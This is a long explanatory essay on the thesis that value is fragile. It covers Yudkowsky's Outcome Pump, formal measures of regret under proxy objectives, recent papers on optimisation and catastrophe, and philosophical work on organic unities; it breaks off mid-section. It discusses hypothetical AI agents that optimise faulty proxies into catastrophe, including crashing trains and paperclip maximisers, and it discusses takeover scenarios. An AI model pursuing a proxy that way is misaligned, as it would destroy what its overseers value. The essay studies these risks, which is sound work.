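# The fragility of value: when small changes in an outcome make a large difference to how good it is

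## What the claim that value is fragile says, and where it comes from

The fragility of value is the thesis that an outcome can be almost the same as a good one and still be worth little or nothing by human standards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), named the thesis in January 2009. People have mostly used it as a premise in arguments about AI. If it is not enough for a powerful system's goals to nearly match human ones, then whoever builds the system has to specify those goals very precisely. The thesis itself is about value, though, and its best-known illustration, which Yudkowsky published in 2007, does not involve AI.

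### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a device called the Outcome Pump, which makes some events more probable and others less. Inside it a tiny time machine resets time unless a specified thing happens. The user can also grade the resets, giving each possible outcome its own reset probability. If an outcome $w$ has ordinary probability $p(w)$ and reset probability $r(w)$, the pump delivers it with probability proportional to

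$$p(w)\,(1 - r(w)).$$

If the pump has a 99% chance of resetting when a fair coin lands heads and a 1% chance when it lands tails, the final result will be tails with odds of 99 to 1. The pump has no mind, so it can't misunderstand a request or act out of malice.

Now suppose your elderly mother is inside a burning building and you are in a wheelchair. You can't give the pump instructions in English, but it has 3D scanners and pattern-matching software. You use her photograph to identify her body, and you set the reset probability to fall as she gets farther from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her broken body into the air, away from the centre at great speed. This meets your specification. The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and any future in which you press it has a reset probability of nearly 1. A burning beam falls on you before you can reach the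 button.

This example contains most of the terms needed to discuss fragility. An *outcome* is a complete way things could turn out, including what happens to the mother, to you and to everyone else in the street. A *description* represents an outcome and usually leaves most of it out. Yours kept only the mother's distance from the centre, so it was the same whether she was alive or dead at forty metres. Your *value function*, $u$, gives every outcome a number for how good it is by your values, with the mother safe and well near the top. Distance from the centre is a *proxy*, $u'$, an imperfect copy of $u$ that the pump uses in its place. The proxy is reasonable because, at ordinary fires, people who are farther from the building are generally safer. *Optimisation* is the push towards outcomes that score high, and when the push is hard enough, the ordinary connection between distance and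 safety stops holding.

How hard the pump must optimise before it favours the explosion depends on how much likelier a rescue is to begin with. Rescuers carry people out of burning buildings far more often than explosions throw them out. Suppose, as an invented figure, that a rescue is 1,000 times likelier. By the formula above, the pump will favour the explosion only if that outcome is more than 1,000 times as likely as the rescue to escape a reset. If a user asked for a modest distance within twenty minutes, with no bonus for going farther, the fire brigade would quite possibly carry out the rescue. This assumes that chance events could still bring the brigade in that time, which depends on the physics of the particular fire. A reset function that keeps rewarding extra distance is much more dangerous. The proxy is therefore only part of the cause of a bad outcome. The rest is *dynamics*,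 meaning everything that connects an agent's aims to what happens: how much power it has, how hard it optimises, and whether anyone can reach the button.

Adding conditions to the wish helps less than one would hope. In Yudkowsky's telling, if the wish also rules out scattering the building's materials, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. In a later retelling, *Value is Complex and Fragile*, a more careful user asks for her to be sitting comfortably in the next chair within ten minutes, with no physical or mental damage. Thirteen firemen rush in and one brings her out, but the other twelve die or suffer crippling injuries.

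That last outcome is terrible but not worthless, since the mother is alive and well. The same is true of many of the variations in Yudkowsky's 2007 essay. These are *perturbations*, changes made to an outcome or a value function to see how much value is lost. In one, the mother escapes traumatised because a purple monster carried her out. In another, she lands on a desert island, cut off from everyone she knows. In a third, the family dog runs to alert a fireman and is killed by a car. You would rank all of these below a clean rescue and above her death. They are good evidence that many things matter to you, but poor evidence that losing any one of them loses everything.

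Whether the explosion counts as a near miss depends on the *distance measure*, the rule for how far apart two outcomes are. If the rule compares only the mother's final position, the explosion and a rescue may count as the same outcome. If it compares the positions of all the bricks, the two are far apart. If it compares one-line reports of the event, they might differ only in the word "alive".

Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." In May 2024 he added a note to the essay, complaining that people were citing it as a prediction that superintelligent machines would fail to understand human values. He wrote that he had meant that human values take a lot of information to specify, which bears on what one would have to get a machine to *want*. The story supports him, since none of the bad outcomes in it are caused by the pump's failure to understand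 the user.

### The claim of 2009

The wish in the burning building example leaves out nearly everything, but Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile*, published on 29 January 2009, makes a bolder claim about agents that leave out very little.

He opened with the broad version of the claim, that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" shapes it. He did not define metamorals, but in the essay the word seems to mean the standards people use to judge and revise their moral rules. A little later he put the claim more softly, as a matter of "very high probability".

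The claim concerns value by human standards, but a future can be good by those standards without looking human. Yudkowsky imagined an opponent who would gladly hand the galaxy to strange beings with strange interests. He replied that he too would welcome a galaxy full of people whose lives he could not understand, and that this is how things look when they go well. But he argued that such a galaxy would come about only if somebody wanted a rich and surprising universe and acted on that wish. A paperclip maximiser, the stock example of an agent that wants only as many paperclips as possible, has no such wish. Greater intelligence would not give it one, because it would judge any change to its goals by the number of paperclips that resulted. On his account, humans prefer variety and discovery because of their particular evolutionary history, and other minds need not share that preference.

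The word "fragile" refers to a narrower claim. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine a mind with almost all of human value but one piece missing, such as the dislike of endless repetition, the wish for experiences to be real, or the concern that anybody be conscious at all. He argued that the future would be worthless in each case. He added a qualification that summaries often omit: "Not every single blow will shatter all value", although "more than one possible 'single blow' will do so".

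Taken literally, this means that human value has at least two components, each of which would be fatal to lose on its own. That does not imply the broad claim. Suppose value had 100 components, of which exactly two were fatal to lose. An agent missing one component at random would leave the future intact 98 times in 100, and an agent missing fifty at random would keep both fatal ones about one time in four. The narrow claim would still be true, yet a nearly human set of values would usually turn out fine. To establish the broad claim, one has to know how many components are fatal to lose and how likely an agent is to miss them, or else argue that an agent without the inheritance would lack almost everything at once.

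Yudkowsky wrote that the defence of the claim rested on three-quarters of his posts at the blog Overcoming Bias, and that he was only stating the conclusion. He also admitted that he did not quite know whether one of his three cases, a mind that makes real discoveries without experiencing them, is possible.

Yudkowsky's later statements of the claim vary in strength. The conference version, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), is the mildest. It recommends detailed learning of human values as a wise strategy, and calls the problem of building a beneficial superintelligence solvable, though not simply. The strongest is in *Complexity of value*, an encyclopaedia entry he last edited in 2016. There he imagined gradually mutating an exact, 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness. The value that an AI produces from the mutated text "falls off rapidly", he wrote, so an AI with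 950 of the bytes may create 0% of the value, rather than the 95% one might expect. This is a much stronger claim than "more than one possible single blow", because mutation covers errors of every sort. But the entry's only example is, as before, an omission, in which the definition is complete except for the conscious observer. Katja Grace, another writer on AI risk, later objected that such omissions are a rather special way of being slightly wrong.

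### Complex and fragile

People often run "value is complex" and "value is fragile" together. LessWrong's *Complexity of value*, a wiki page on the forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's blogging, defines them side by side. Value is complex if it has high Kolmogorov complexity, which is to say that even the shortest program that reproduces it is long. Value is fragile if losing a small part of the rules could give results that most people would find unacceptable. ("Unacceptable" is a good deal weaker than "almost nothing of worth".)

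The case for complexity starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people seem to value for their own sake, including life, consciousness, knowledge, beauty, love, freedom, adventure and good reputation. Some of these may only be means to others. For example, a little more freedom often makes a person a little happier, so we might value freedom only for the happiness it brings. Yudkowsky responded in his 2016 entry by asking what a powerful agent would build if it cared only about happiness. It would have better ways to produce happiness than giving people freedom, and would fill the world with brains set to maximum pleasure. If you think something would be lost in that world because people would have no freedom, you don't value freedom merely as a means to happiness.

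Yudkowsky also offered a counting argument that most long strings have no short description. There are 256<sup>10</sup> times as many strings of 1,000 bytes as of 990 bytes, so fewer than one in 10<sup>24</sup> of the longer strings can be described in 990 bytes. The entry gives one in 1,024, which is true but a much looser bound than necessary. The argument gives some reason to doubt that a neat formula could capture human value, but no more than that, because human values weren't drawn at random from all strings, and a product of evolution may well have structure that a random string lacks. He granted that no central demonstration rules out every simple proposal.

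The complexity of value does not imply its fragility, nor the reverse. LessWrong compares fragile value to a telephone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right does not connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. The number is fragile even though it is only ten digits long. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a research note, gives an even smaller example, in which a minus sign is put in front of a value function. This changes essentially one bit, but an agent that optimises the result will produce the worst outcome available, however simple the original function was.

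For complexity without fragility, imagine that an outcome consists of 1,000 dials, each of which an agent can set independently anywhere between 0 and 1. Each dial $w_i$ has an ideal setting $t_i$, and the ideal settings follow no pattern, so there is no way to state them except one by one. Let the value of an outcome be

$$u(w) = 1 - \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000}(w_i - t_i)^2.$$

An agent that knows 950 of the settings and nothing about the other fifty loses at most 5% of the value, even with all fifty at the wrong end of the scale. An agent that has every setting wrong by 0.01 loses one part in ten thousand. In this smooth, convex case, which the note contrasts with its minus sign, small changes in the parameters have small effects.

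Now keep the same dials and the same settings, and multiply where the formula above adds:

$$u(w) = \prod_{i=1}^{1000}\left(1 - (w_i - t_i)^2\right).$$

If a dial should be at 1 but is at 0, its factor is zero, so the whole outcome has zero value however well the agent sets the other 999 dials. The two functions are equally long to write down, but they combine the parts differently, and a count of bytes does not capture that difference. We would expect Yudkowsky's 95% if human value resembled the sum, and his 0% if some parts of it behaved like factors in the product.

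### What the claim leaves open

Anyone testing the claim first has to decide what is being changed. In the burning building example, the user gives the pump a faulty proxy, and the loss depends partly on what the pump can do with it. But one could also leave agents out, compare two finished outcomes, and ask whether a small difference between them makes a large difference to how good they are.

We also need a measure to call a change "small". An error of fifty bytes in a thousand is 5% of the text only in one particular code. In another code, the clause about conscious observers might take up two bytes or half the document. The example of the nine correct digits has the same problem, because two telephone numbers can differ by one digit while their owners have nothing in common.

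The remaining choice is which changes count. A deliberate omission, a flipped sign and a scatter of tiny random errors can all be small by some measure, but the dials example shows that their effects can differ greatly. A claim of fragility therefore needs a *perturbation distribution*, which specifies the changes under consideration and how likely each one is. The research note's forecast is that, under plausible optimisation, a non-trivial fraction of the approximate values an AI might really end up with would lead to catastrophe, and a non-trivial fraction would lead somewhere good. Neither fraction has a definite size without a distribution over those approximations.

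## Changing the outcome and changing the value function are different tests

Suppose a planner has designed a good town, and you want to know how easily it could lose its value. You could move one road by a few metres and ask whether the town is still good. Or you could slightly change the planner's idea of a good town and have her design a new one from scratch. In the second test, the change to her values is small, but the new town may look nothing like the old one.

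Moving the road tests *outcome sensitivity*, which is how much $u$ changes when the outcome changes by a given distance. If $d$ is the distance measure and $\delta$ is the largest change under consideration, the outcome sensitivity at $w$ is

$$S_{\text{out}}(w,\delta)=\max_{w':\,d(w,w')\le\delta}|u(w)-u(w')|.$$

This formula only compares finished outcomes and involves no agent. It takes the worst case within distance $\delta$, but one could also average over a distribution of perturbations.

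Changing the planner's ideas tests *specification sensitivity*, which is how much value, measured by $u$, an agent loses by pursuing a slightly wrong $u'$. Let $R$ be the set of outcomes that the agent can bring about, and let $w_{u'}$ be the one with the highest score on $u'$. The loss, or *regret*, is

$$\text{regret}(u',R)=\max_{w\in R}u(w)-u(w_{u'}).$$

The worst case over all proxies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $u$ is then

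$$S_{\text{spec}}(\varepsilon,R)=\max_{u':\,D(u,u')\le\varepsilon}\text{regret}(u',R),$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two value functions are, just as $d$ does for outcomes.

Short statements of the fragility thesis are usually about outcomes, but Yudkowsky's 2009 examples are about agents. A mind that didn't dislike repetition might replay one experience forever, and the resulting universe wouldn't be close to a good future by most measures. So he could be right about that mind even if every outcome close to a good one were also good.

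### A gentle slope and a long reach

Imagine that all outcomes lie on a line, with the best one at 0, and that value falls by 0.001 for each unit of distance from it:

$$u(w)=1-0.001|w|.$$

Outcome sensitivity is low everywhere, since a step of one unit never changes the value by more than 0.001. Suppose an agent maximizes a proxy that adds a small bonus for going right, $u'(w)=u(w)+0.0011w$. To the right of 0 the bonus slightly outweighs the fall in $u$, so $u'$ rises by 0.0001 per unit and the agent goes as far right as it can.

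| Agent's reach | Value of the outcome it picks | Regret | Largest gap between $u'$ and $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.1 |

The agent with the longest reach loses everything, even though $u$ has no cliff. If the bonus were 0.0009 per unit instead of 0.0011, the agent would stay at 0 and lose nothing, however far it could go.

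Whether this proxy is "slightly wrong" depends on $D$. Its slope is never off by more than 0.0011, but at a reach of 1,000 the largest gap between the two functions is larger than the whole range of $u$. Capping that gap would have limited the loss.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a related result about limited power. In their model, a designer cares about outcomes, and an agent that knows its environment chooses the policy, or rule for acting, that scores best on a proxy for what the designer wants. They compare the outcome of this policy with a baseline, the best expected outcome of a policy chosen without knowing anything about the environment or the designer's wishes. For the baseline, they have in mind something like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there.

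A penalty then discourages the agent from straying from the baseline policies. However little information the proxy can carry about what the designer wants, some choice of proxy and penalty strength lets the agent beat the baseline. The proof assumes only that baseline policies that look equally good beforehand sometimes turn out differently. It shows that a suitable penalty exists, but the designer would still have to find it.

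Marklund and colleagues argue that without any such limit, a very capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless its proxy carries an impractically large amount of information. Their main theorem for this case assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. This makes the landscape about as rugged as possible, the opposite of the gentle line above. So on either kind of landscape, a wrong proxy can be ruinous and a cautious limit on power can help.

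### A cliff that the agent never crosses

For the reverse case, let $u$ be 1 within 100 units of the centre and 0 beyond. The outcomes at 99.9 and 100.1 are close, but one is perfect and the other worthless, so outcome sensitivity at the edge is as high as it can be. An agent whose reach is 50 still loses nothing, whatever its proxy $u'$, and neither does an agent whose reach is 1,000 if $u'$ has its highest point within 100 units of the centre.

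*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the role of reach with an example in which two trains approach a junction and an agent controls a switch for each train. The proxy matches human values in every state but one.

| Setting of the switches | Human value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
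| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Flipping one switch can reduce the value from 0.7 to 0, and an agent that maximises the proxy will crash the trains. Now suppose engineers fit a mechanical lock that stops both trains from turning at once. The agent then sends both trains straight and its regret is zero, even though human values, the proxy and the drop from 0.7 to 0 haven't changed. The lock doesn't protect against every error. A proxy that gave 1.0 to "only train 1 turns" would still lead to a regret of 0.5.

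Cross and colleagues also prove a theorem about continuous value functions that range from 0 to 1. For any tolerance and any probability, however small, there is a proxy that differs from $u$ by more than the tolerance with no more than that probability, yet an agent that optimises it without bound drives human value to its minimum. They build the proxy by adding a very thin spike to $u$ at its worst outcome, along with some smaller adjustments. The construction works on both the gentlest and the steepest value functions, so if "close" means "rarely far off", the worst case is equally bad for all of them and doesn't show which are fragile.

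Cross and colleagues add that they have proved only that such proxies exist, and that this one isn't a particularly natural product of training. In his informal account, *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* (2026), Cross notes that a cap on the error at every outcome would exclude the worst proxies, but he doubts that anyone could guarantee such a cap in practice.

### Can the dynamics be left out?

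Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, reviewed the essay in which Grace made her objection and complained that people were debating fragility as a yes-or-no question. He saw fragility as a measure of sensitivity, which has no definite size until someone specifies the perturbations and the dynamics.

Two people can agree on $u$, on $u'$ and on the distance between them, and still disagree about whether value is fragile. One thinks it is, expecting a single system to seize control and maximise $u'$, while the other expects many limited systems whose mistakes people correct as they go, and so thinks it isn't. On Turner's account, they disagree about what kinds of AI people will build and how much control people will keep. He would rather fix the dynamics and ask which perturbations do damage, or fix the perturbations and ask which dynamics can withstand them.

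The railway example supports him. Cross and colleagues give optimising power its own parameter, $k$. One kind of optimiser in their model multiplies the starting probability of each outcome by $e^{k u'(w)}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, much as the Outcome Pump does with its reset probabilities. If all four settings start out equally likely and only $k$ changes, the expected human value under the faulty proxy falls from 0.5 at $k=0$ to about 0.26 at $k=10$ and 0.006 at $k=50$.

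The layout of the environment can matter just as much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that moves among three states. The common state has a reward of 0, the means has −1, and the end has a large positive reward. The agent has to pass through the means to reach the end, and then it returns to the common state for a long wait.

Suppose the end is worth 1,000 and a full circuit takes 100 steps on average. The agent's best policy is to keep going round, which earns an average of 9.99 per step. Suppose also that the proxy gives the means a reward of +50. A system that learns from people's choices can make this kind of mistake, because people often choose things for what they lead to. Under the proxy, going round earns 10.5 per step and staying at the means earns 50. The agent stays, and its true average is −1, the lowest of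 any policy.

If the agent could not stay at the means, the same error would do no harm. An error of 51 is large compared with the true averages of all possible policies, which run only from −1 to 9.99 because the agent can't visit the end often. The prize of 1,000 is therefore the wrong comparison.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied to Turner that leaving the dynamics out was desirable. He argued that the point of a concept such as fragility is to study it once and reuse the answer in many scenarios. He first suggested putting whatever is specific to each scenario into the distance measure, which is not given in advance anyway. Turner asked whether one wouldn't still need some dynamics.

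Wentworth then wrote the value of an agent's decision $X$ as $u(W(X))$, where $W(X)$ is the outcome it leads to. This value depends on both the values and the dynamics. He proposed setting $X$ aside and studying $u$ over outcomes directly, by asking which perturbations leave the best outcome under $u'$ nearly the best under $u$ when both are optimized under the same constraints. In any particular scenario, the constraints specify which outcomes the dynamics can reach, as $R$ does in the regret formula. Turner agreed that this was basically what he had in mind, though he hadn't decided whether there were good theorems to find.

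Wentworth's version is more general, because someone who has mapped $u$ can take one $R$ from a forecast of rapid takeover and another from a forecast of competing firms without mapping $u$ again. This works for an agent that always picks the highest-scoring outcome in $R$. It fits weaker optimisers less well, since the railway results varied with $k$ while $R$ stayed the same. One could replace the single best outcome with a probability for each outcome, but calculating those probabilities would again require modelling the dynamics.

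A designer may also have to choose a proxy before anyone knows $R$. Marklund and colleagues define the attainability of an outcome as the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment can bring it about. Suppose each safe outcome independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. A designer who simply lists safe outcomes should expect to list about a million before reaching one that the agent can attain. Turner's version takes into account which outcomes are attainable, but each answer then applies to a narrower range of cases.

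### Steep and shallow directions

Wentworth sketched a small model of what a general answer might look like. Near a smooth peak, a value function is shaped like an upturned bowl, which may be much steeper in some directions than in others. For an outcome with two features, $x$ and $y$, take

$$u(x,y)=1-50x^2-0.005y^2.$$

A step of 0.1 from the peak along $x$ lowers $u$ by 0.5, while the same step along $y$ lowers it by only 0.00005. It takes a step of 10 along $y$ to lower $u$ by 0.5. The second derivatives of $u$ along $x$ and $y$, −100 and −0.01, are the *eigenvalues* of its matrix of second derivatives at the peak. They measure how sharply $u$ curves along each of the directions in which it curves independently. If the constraints allow outcomes to vary only along $y$, all those near the peak are nearly as good as the best. But if outcomes can vary along $x$, a proxy that shifts the chosen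 outcome even slightly in that direction does real harm.

The result reverses if we fix the size of the error in the value function instead of the size of the move. With the proxy $u'=u+0.1x$, the peak is at $x=0.001$ and the agent loses 0.00005. With $u'=u+0.1y$, the peak is at $y=10$ and the agent loses 0.5. The same error moves the peak 10,000 times as far along $y$ because the true value falls much more slowly in that direction. As with the gentle line, the loss along $y$ also depends on how far the agent can move. An agent that could go only one unit would lose just 0.005.

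Wentworth himself said that the model has a very long list of problems. It approximates value only near the peak, and at $x=1$ the formula already gives −49. It can't represent a cliff. It also assumes that the best outcome lies at a smooth peak, but scarce resources may put the best available outcome at the edge of what is possible, where value can fall in proportion to the step rather than its square. The eigenvalues also depend on the units. Measuring $x$ in units ten times as large changes −100 to −10,000, even though the outcomes are the same.

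### Similar minds and similar values

Both tests take value functions as given, but people start with a mixture of desires and moral convictions, and their values may change as they think them over. A small difference between two minds could therefore grow or disappear before anyone optimises anything. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, separates two claims that are easy to confuse here:

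- *Value fragility* is the claim that if two agents have slightly different considered values, a future optimised very intensely for one agent's values will by default be quite low in value by the other's.
- *Extremely non-convergent reflection* is the claim that two agents with slightly different psychological profiles will end up, after reflection, with at least somewhat different values.

Carlsmith's value fragility is the claim that specification sensitivity is high, and it applies to any two agents, human or not. It could be true even if reflection converges. If a thousand slightly different people all arrived at exactly the same $u$, a small change to $u$ might still be disastrous under strong optimisation, even though none of them would make that change.

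The fragility claim could also be false even if reflection fails to converge. Suppose each of the thousand people ends up with a different value function, shaped like the plateau with cliffs at its edges, and each person's favourite outcome lies well inside everyone else's plateau. They never agree, but any of them would be happy with a future built to another's taste. Carlsmith uses the term *real-world divergence* for the bleak conclusion that two people who differ slightly today would each find the other's ideal future nearly worthless. That conclusion follows only if value is fragile and reflection fails to converge.

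His best guess is that extremely non-convergent reflection is false, since he expects small variations on a single person often to reach the same values. When he tries to imagine futures optimised for the considered values of various other people, he would not be surprised if they were pretty great. He admits that these intuitions are hazy and thinks the terms are still too imprecise for a clear verdict.

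He also gives cases in which value fragility fails. An agent that cares somewhat about how things go by another's values may also promote those values while optimising for its own. Someone who mainly wants a world without suffering may be fairly content with a universe of paperclips. An agent that wants at least one paperclip will be delighted by what a paperclip maximiser produces, but the maximiser would be badly disappointed by a world with only one. Regret can therefore change greatly when $u$ and $u'$ are swapped.

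Convergence helps little if the agent never reflects, or doesn't act on the result. Carlsmith imagines an AI that would have chosen staples on reflection but optimises for paperclips anyway. This outcome is no better for humans than if the AI had still chosen paperclips on reflection.

He suspects that *slightly* different values lead to very different outcomes only under fairly extreme optimisation. An AI with a slightly odd idea of honesty might act much like an honest one in ordinary circumstances and differ from it only when searching a much wider range of options, a pattern known as extremal Goodhart. Even mild pursuit of paperclips would produce little that humans care about, but a love of paperclips is much more than slightly different from human values.

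## Can a small difference in an outcome make a large difference to its value?

Leaving agents and proxies aside, we can ask whether two similar outcomes can differ greatly in value. Most philosophers accept that value *supervenes* on other facts, meaning that two outcomes can't differ in value unless they also differ in some other respect. Theron Pummer's *Sorites on What Matters* (2022) discusses a stronger principle, *similarity-based supervenience*, on which two outcomes can't differ *greatly* in value unless they also differ greatly in some other respect. If this principle is true, a small change in an outcome can't make a large difference to its value.

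Yudkowsky's examples suggest an argument against the stronger principle:

1. *Necessity.* Some features are each necessary for an outcome to have much worth.
2. *Smallness.* Removing one of these features leaves the outcome otherwise almost unchanged.
3. *Conclusion.* So a small change can remove almost all of an outcome's worth.

An outcome that lacks one feature but is otherwise unchanged can still be very different. If everybody in a town vanished, the town would be otherwise unchanged, with the same roads and houses, but the change would be large. The argument therefore shows that a small difference in an outcome can make a large difference to its value only if the missing feature was a small part of the outcome.

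### Three futures with one thing missing

*Value is Fragile* describes a mind that has nearly all human values but doesn't dislike repetition. It finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time, across as much of space as it can reach. Yudkowsky expected similar behaviour from most agents that maximise something. He thought they would explore only while exploring was worthwhile, then keep choosing the best option found so far.

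How much value a future loses when it lacks variety depends on how much repeats are worth. Suppose a good future consists of 1,000 different episodes, each worth 1. If repeats count in full, 1,000 copies of one episode are worth just as much. If repeats count for nothing, the copies are worth 1 in total, a loss of 99.9%. If each repeat keeps a tenth of its value, about a tenth of the total is left. Yudkowsky's verdict therefore depends on repeats being worth almost nothing, which people who endorse endlessly repeated bliss would deny. He also can't argue that the mind living through the repeats would suffer, because a mind that isn't bothered by repetition won't be bored.

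The change isn't small, either. It can be described briefly as "the same again", but it makes 999 of the 1,000 episodes different from what they would have been.

Another of Yudkowsky's imagined minds wants the feelings that humans most enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. Yudkowsky called this mind its own "experience machine", after Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment. Nozick asked whether readers would plug into a machine that could give them any experiences they liked. He thought they would refuse, because people want to do things, not just feel as if they are doing them.

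A refusal shows that people prefer a real life, but not that a simulated one is worthless. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure has value in itself, will say this mind has lost nothing. Someone who values both pleasure and achievement will say it has lost the achievement but kept the pleasure. To agree with Yudkowsky, one has to think pleasure in a discovery is worth almost nothing unless the discovery is real.

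The mind can't notice the change, so a distance measure that compared only its experiences would rate this future as very similar to a good one. But the friend got no help, and the lover doesn't exist. If the good future contained billions of people who loved and helped one another, the two futures are very different. The example also mixes this loss with a second one, since Yudkowsky called this future boring and repetitive because its novelty was an illusion too.

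Suppose a woman's husband only ever pretends to love her, and does it so well that nobody finds out. Her life differs only slightly from one in which he loves her, since her experiences and nearly everything around her are the same. Many people would think the pretence makes her life much worse, but few would call it worthless.

The remaining mind values everything that humans do except subjective experience. It makes genuine discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky wrote that a universe with no one to witness it "might as well not be". Experience is the most plausible example of something an outcome must contain to be good, though not everyone accepts this without qualification. G. E. Moore, in *Principia Ethica* (1903), thought a beautiful world would be better than a heap of filth even if nobody could ever see either. But he also thought the value of unseen beauty was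 negligible compared with the value of someone's being conscious of it.

From the outside, this future might look much like a good one, with the same machines proving the same theorems, though nobody knows whether that is possible. But the experiences in the two futures differ as much as they could, because this future contains none.

Each of these changes takes only a few words to state because it is a rule that applies everywhere, so it can alter every moment of a future.

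### How the parts of an outcome combine

Necessity is true only if losing one feature removes most of the value that the other features seemed to have. That seems impossible if value is *additive*. *The Significance of Value Additivity* defines additivity as the view that the value of a whole is always the sum of the values of its parts. On that view, losing a part reduces the value of the whole by exactly the value of that part.

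Moore warned against assuming that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. He called a whole for which this fails an *organic unity*. His example was the consciousness of a beautiful object. He thought that the object had little value if nobody saw it, and that mere consciousness had little value too, but that together they were worth a great deal. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives more ordinary examples. A team of mediocre footballers who coordinate well may beat a team of brilliant players who don't, and tasty ingredients may make a disgusting dish. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, raises the same issue about a life and its days. If the value of a life isn't just the sum of the values of its days, an excellent day might add very little to a life that already contains a thousand copies of it.

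Moore comes close to Necessity in his chapter *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, where he wrote that each part of an organic unity is a necessary condition for the good that the whole constitutes. A means is also necessary for its effect, but it isn't part of the good thing itself, as these parts are. Still, each part is necessary only for *that* good. A burnt dinner is no longer a good dinner, but the conversation at the table may still be excellent. So losing one part of an organic unity can do disproportionate damage, but it doesn't follow that any feature is necessary for every outcome of much worth. Removing a part can also do disproportionate good, as when a cook saves a dish by leaving out one ingredient.

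*On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on the principle, and Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, defends the unpopular view that the goodness of a thing is always the sum of the goodness of its features. But even an additive theory allows huge losses if the items it adds up are large enough. Suppose that the only things with value of their own are items such as "a person enjoying a real discovery". Removing consciousness would then remove every such item, and the sum would fall to zero.

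Jonathan Dancy's *holism about reasons* gives another account of how this might work. He holds that a feature that counts in favour of something in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. That an object looks red is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the object is blue. Dancy also describes *enablers*, which are conditions that give no support themselves but that other features need in order to give support. Your promise to do something is a reason to do it, and the absence of duress when you promised is an enabler.

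Consciousness could be this kind of enabler, so that discovery and friendship would have value only if somebody experienced them. This would explain how removing consciousness alone could eliminate so much value. But holism also gives reason to doubt Necessity, which requires a feature to be essential to every valuable outcome. Dancy allowed that some features might matter in the same way everywhere, but holism gives no reason to expect this of variety.

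Shelly Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, criticized the use of *contrast arguments* in moral philosophy. These compare two cases that differ in a single factor and draw a general conclusion about how much that factor matters. In an example by James Rachels, one man drowns his young cousin for an inheritance. Another plans to do the same, but finds the child already drowning and just watches. If the two men behave equally badly, it seems that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Kagan objected that this follows only if each factor makes a separate contribution that is added to the others. If factors multiply, the same factor can matter a great deal in one case and not at all in another. If the value is $a\times b$, for example, reducing $b$ from 1 to 0 lowers it by 10 when $a$ is 10 but has no effect when $a$ is 0.

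Yudkowsky's examples are contrasts of this kind. Even if his judgments about them are right, each example shows only what a feature is worth when the other human values are in place.

### Extra track, feathers and birthdays

Many people have the contrary intuition that a trivial physical detail can't matter very much. Judith Jarvis Thomson relied on it in a well-known case from *The Trolley Problem* (1985). A runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Thomson thought it permissible for the bystander to turn it. She then added a stretch of track that joins the side track back to the main one, making a loop. In this version, the man on the side track is heavy enough to stop the trolley. Without him, it would go round the loop and hit the five from the other direction.

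In this version, the bystander needs the man's body to save the others, much like a surgeon who cuts up one healthy patient to save five. Some people are more uncomfortable about turning the trolley here, and surveys have measured how many. Thomson replied that we can't really suppose "that extra bit of track" makes a major moral difference to what the bystander may do.

Thomson's remark is about acts, and it doesn't directly apply to outcomes. Turning the trolley leaves one person dead and five alive, with or without the loop. Someone could think the extra track makes the act wrong without thinking the outcome is any worse. Thomson also warned that judging which acts are worse doesn't by itself settle what an agent may do.

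She later changed her mind about the basic case. According to *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, she came to think she had been wrong to reject Philippa Foot's solution, on which killing one is worse than letting five die. On that principle, the bystander should not turn the trolley in either version, so the track would still make no difference. But the intuition depends on how the change is described. It sounds trivial as "a few more metres of rail", but not when we say that the rescue now works only because the trolley hits him.

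Some small differences have large effects. A feather placed on a balanced scale can knock over the first of a long row of dominoes, and pulling a brick from the middle of a wall can bring down the building. Pummer points out that the small difference in such cases causes many others, which together make the large difference. An outcome includes everything that happens, so the outcome with the feather differs greatly from the outcome without it.

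People also create thresholds. In some countries, a person one day short of eighteen can't vote. Pummer argues that the one day makes a large legal difference only in combination with a law that sets the voting age at eighteen.

Pummer keeps the term *hypersensitivity* for cases in which a slight difference of one sort itself makes a radical difference of another. For example, a person might deserve hell rather than heaven merely because she uttered one more mild obscenity, or a life might be radically better than an otherwise identical one because it contained one fewer stubbed toe. Pummer finds hypersensitivity deeply puzzling and counts it as a serious objection to any theory that implies it. A counterexample to similarity-based supervenience would have to resemble these cases.

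### From torture to a hangnail

There is a family of arguments, called *spectrum arguments*, that seem to force us either to accept such a jump somewhere or to give up something else that we firmly believe. The most famous is due to the philosopher Larry Temkin. Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, sets out a version with three premises:

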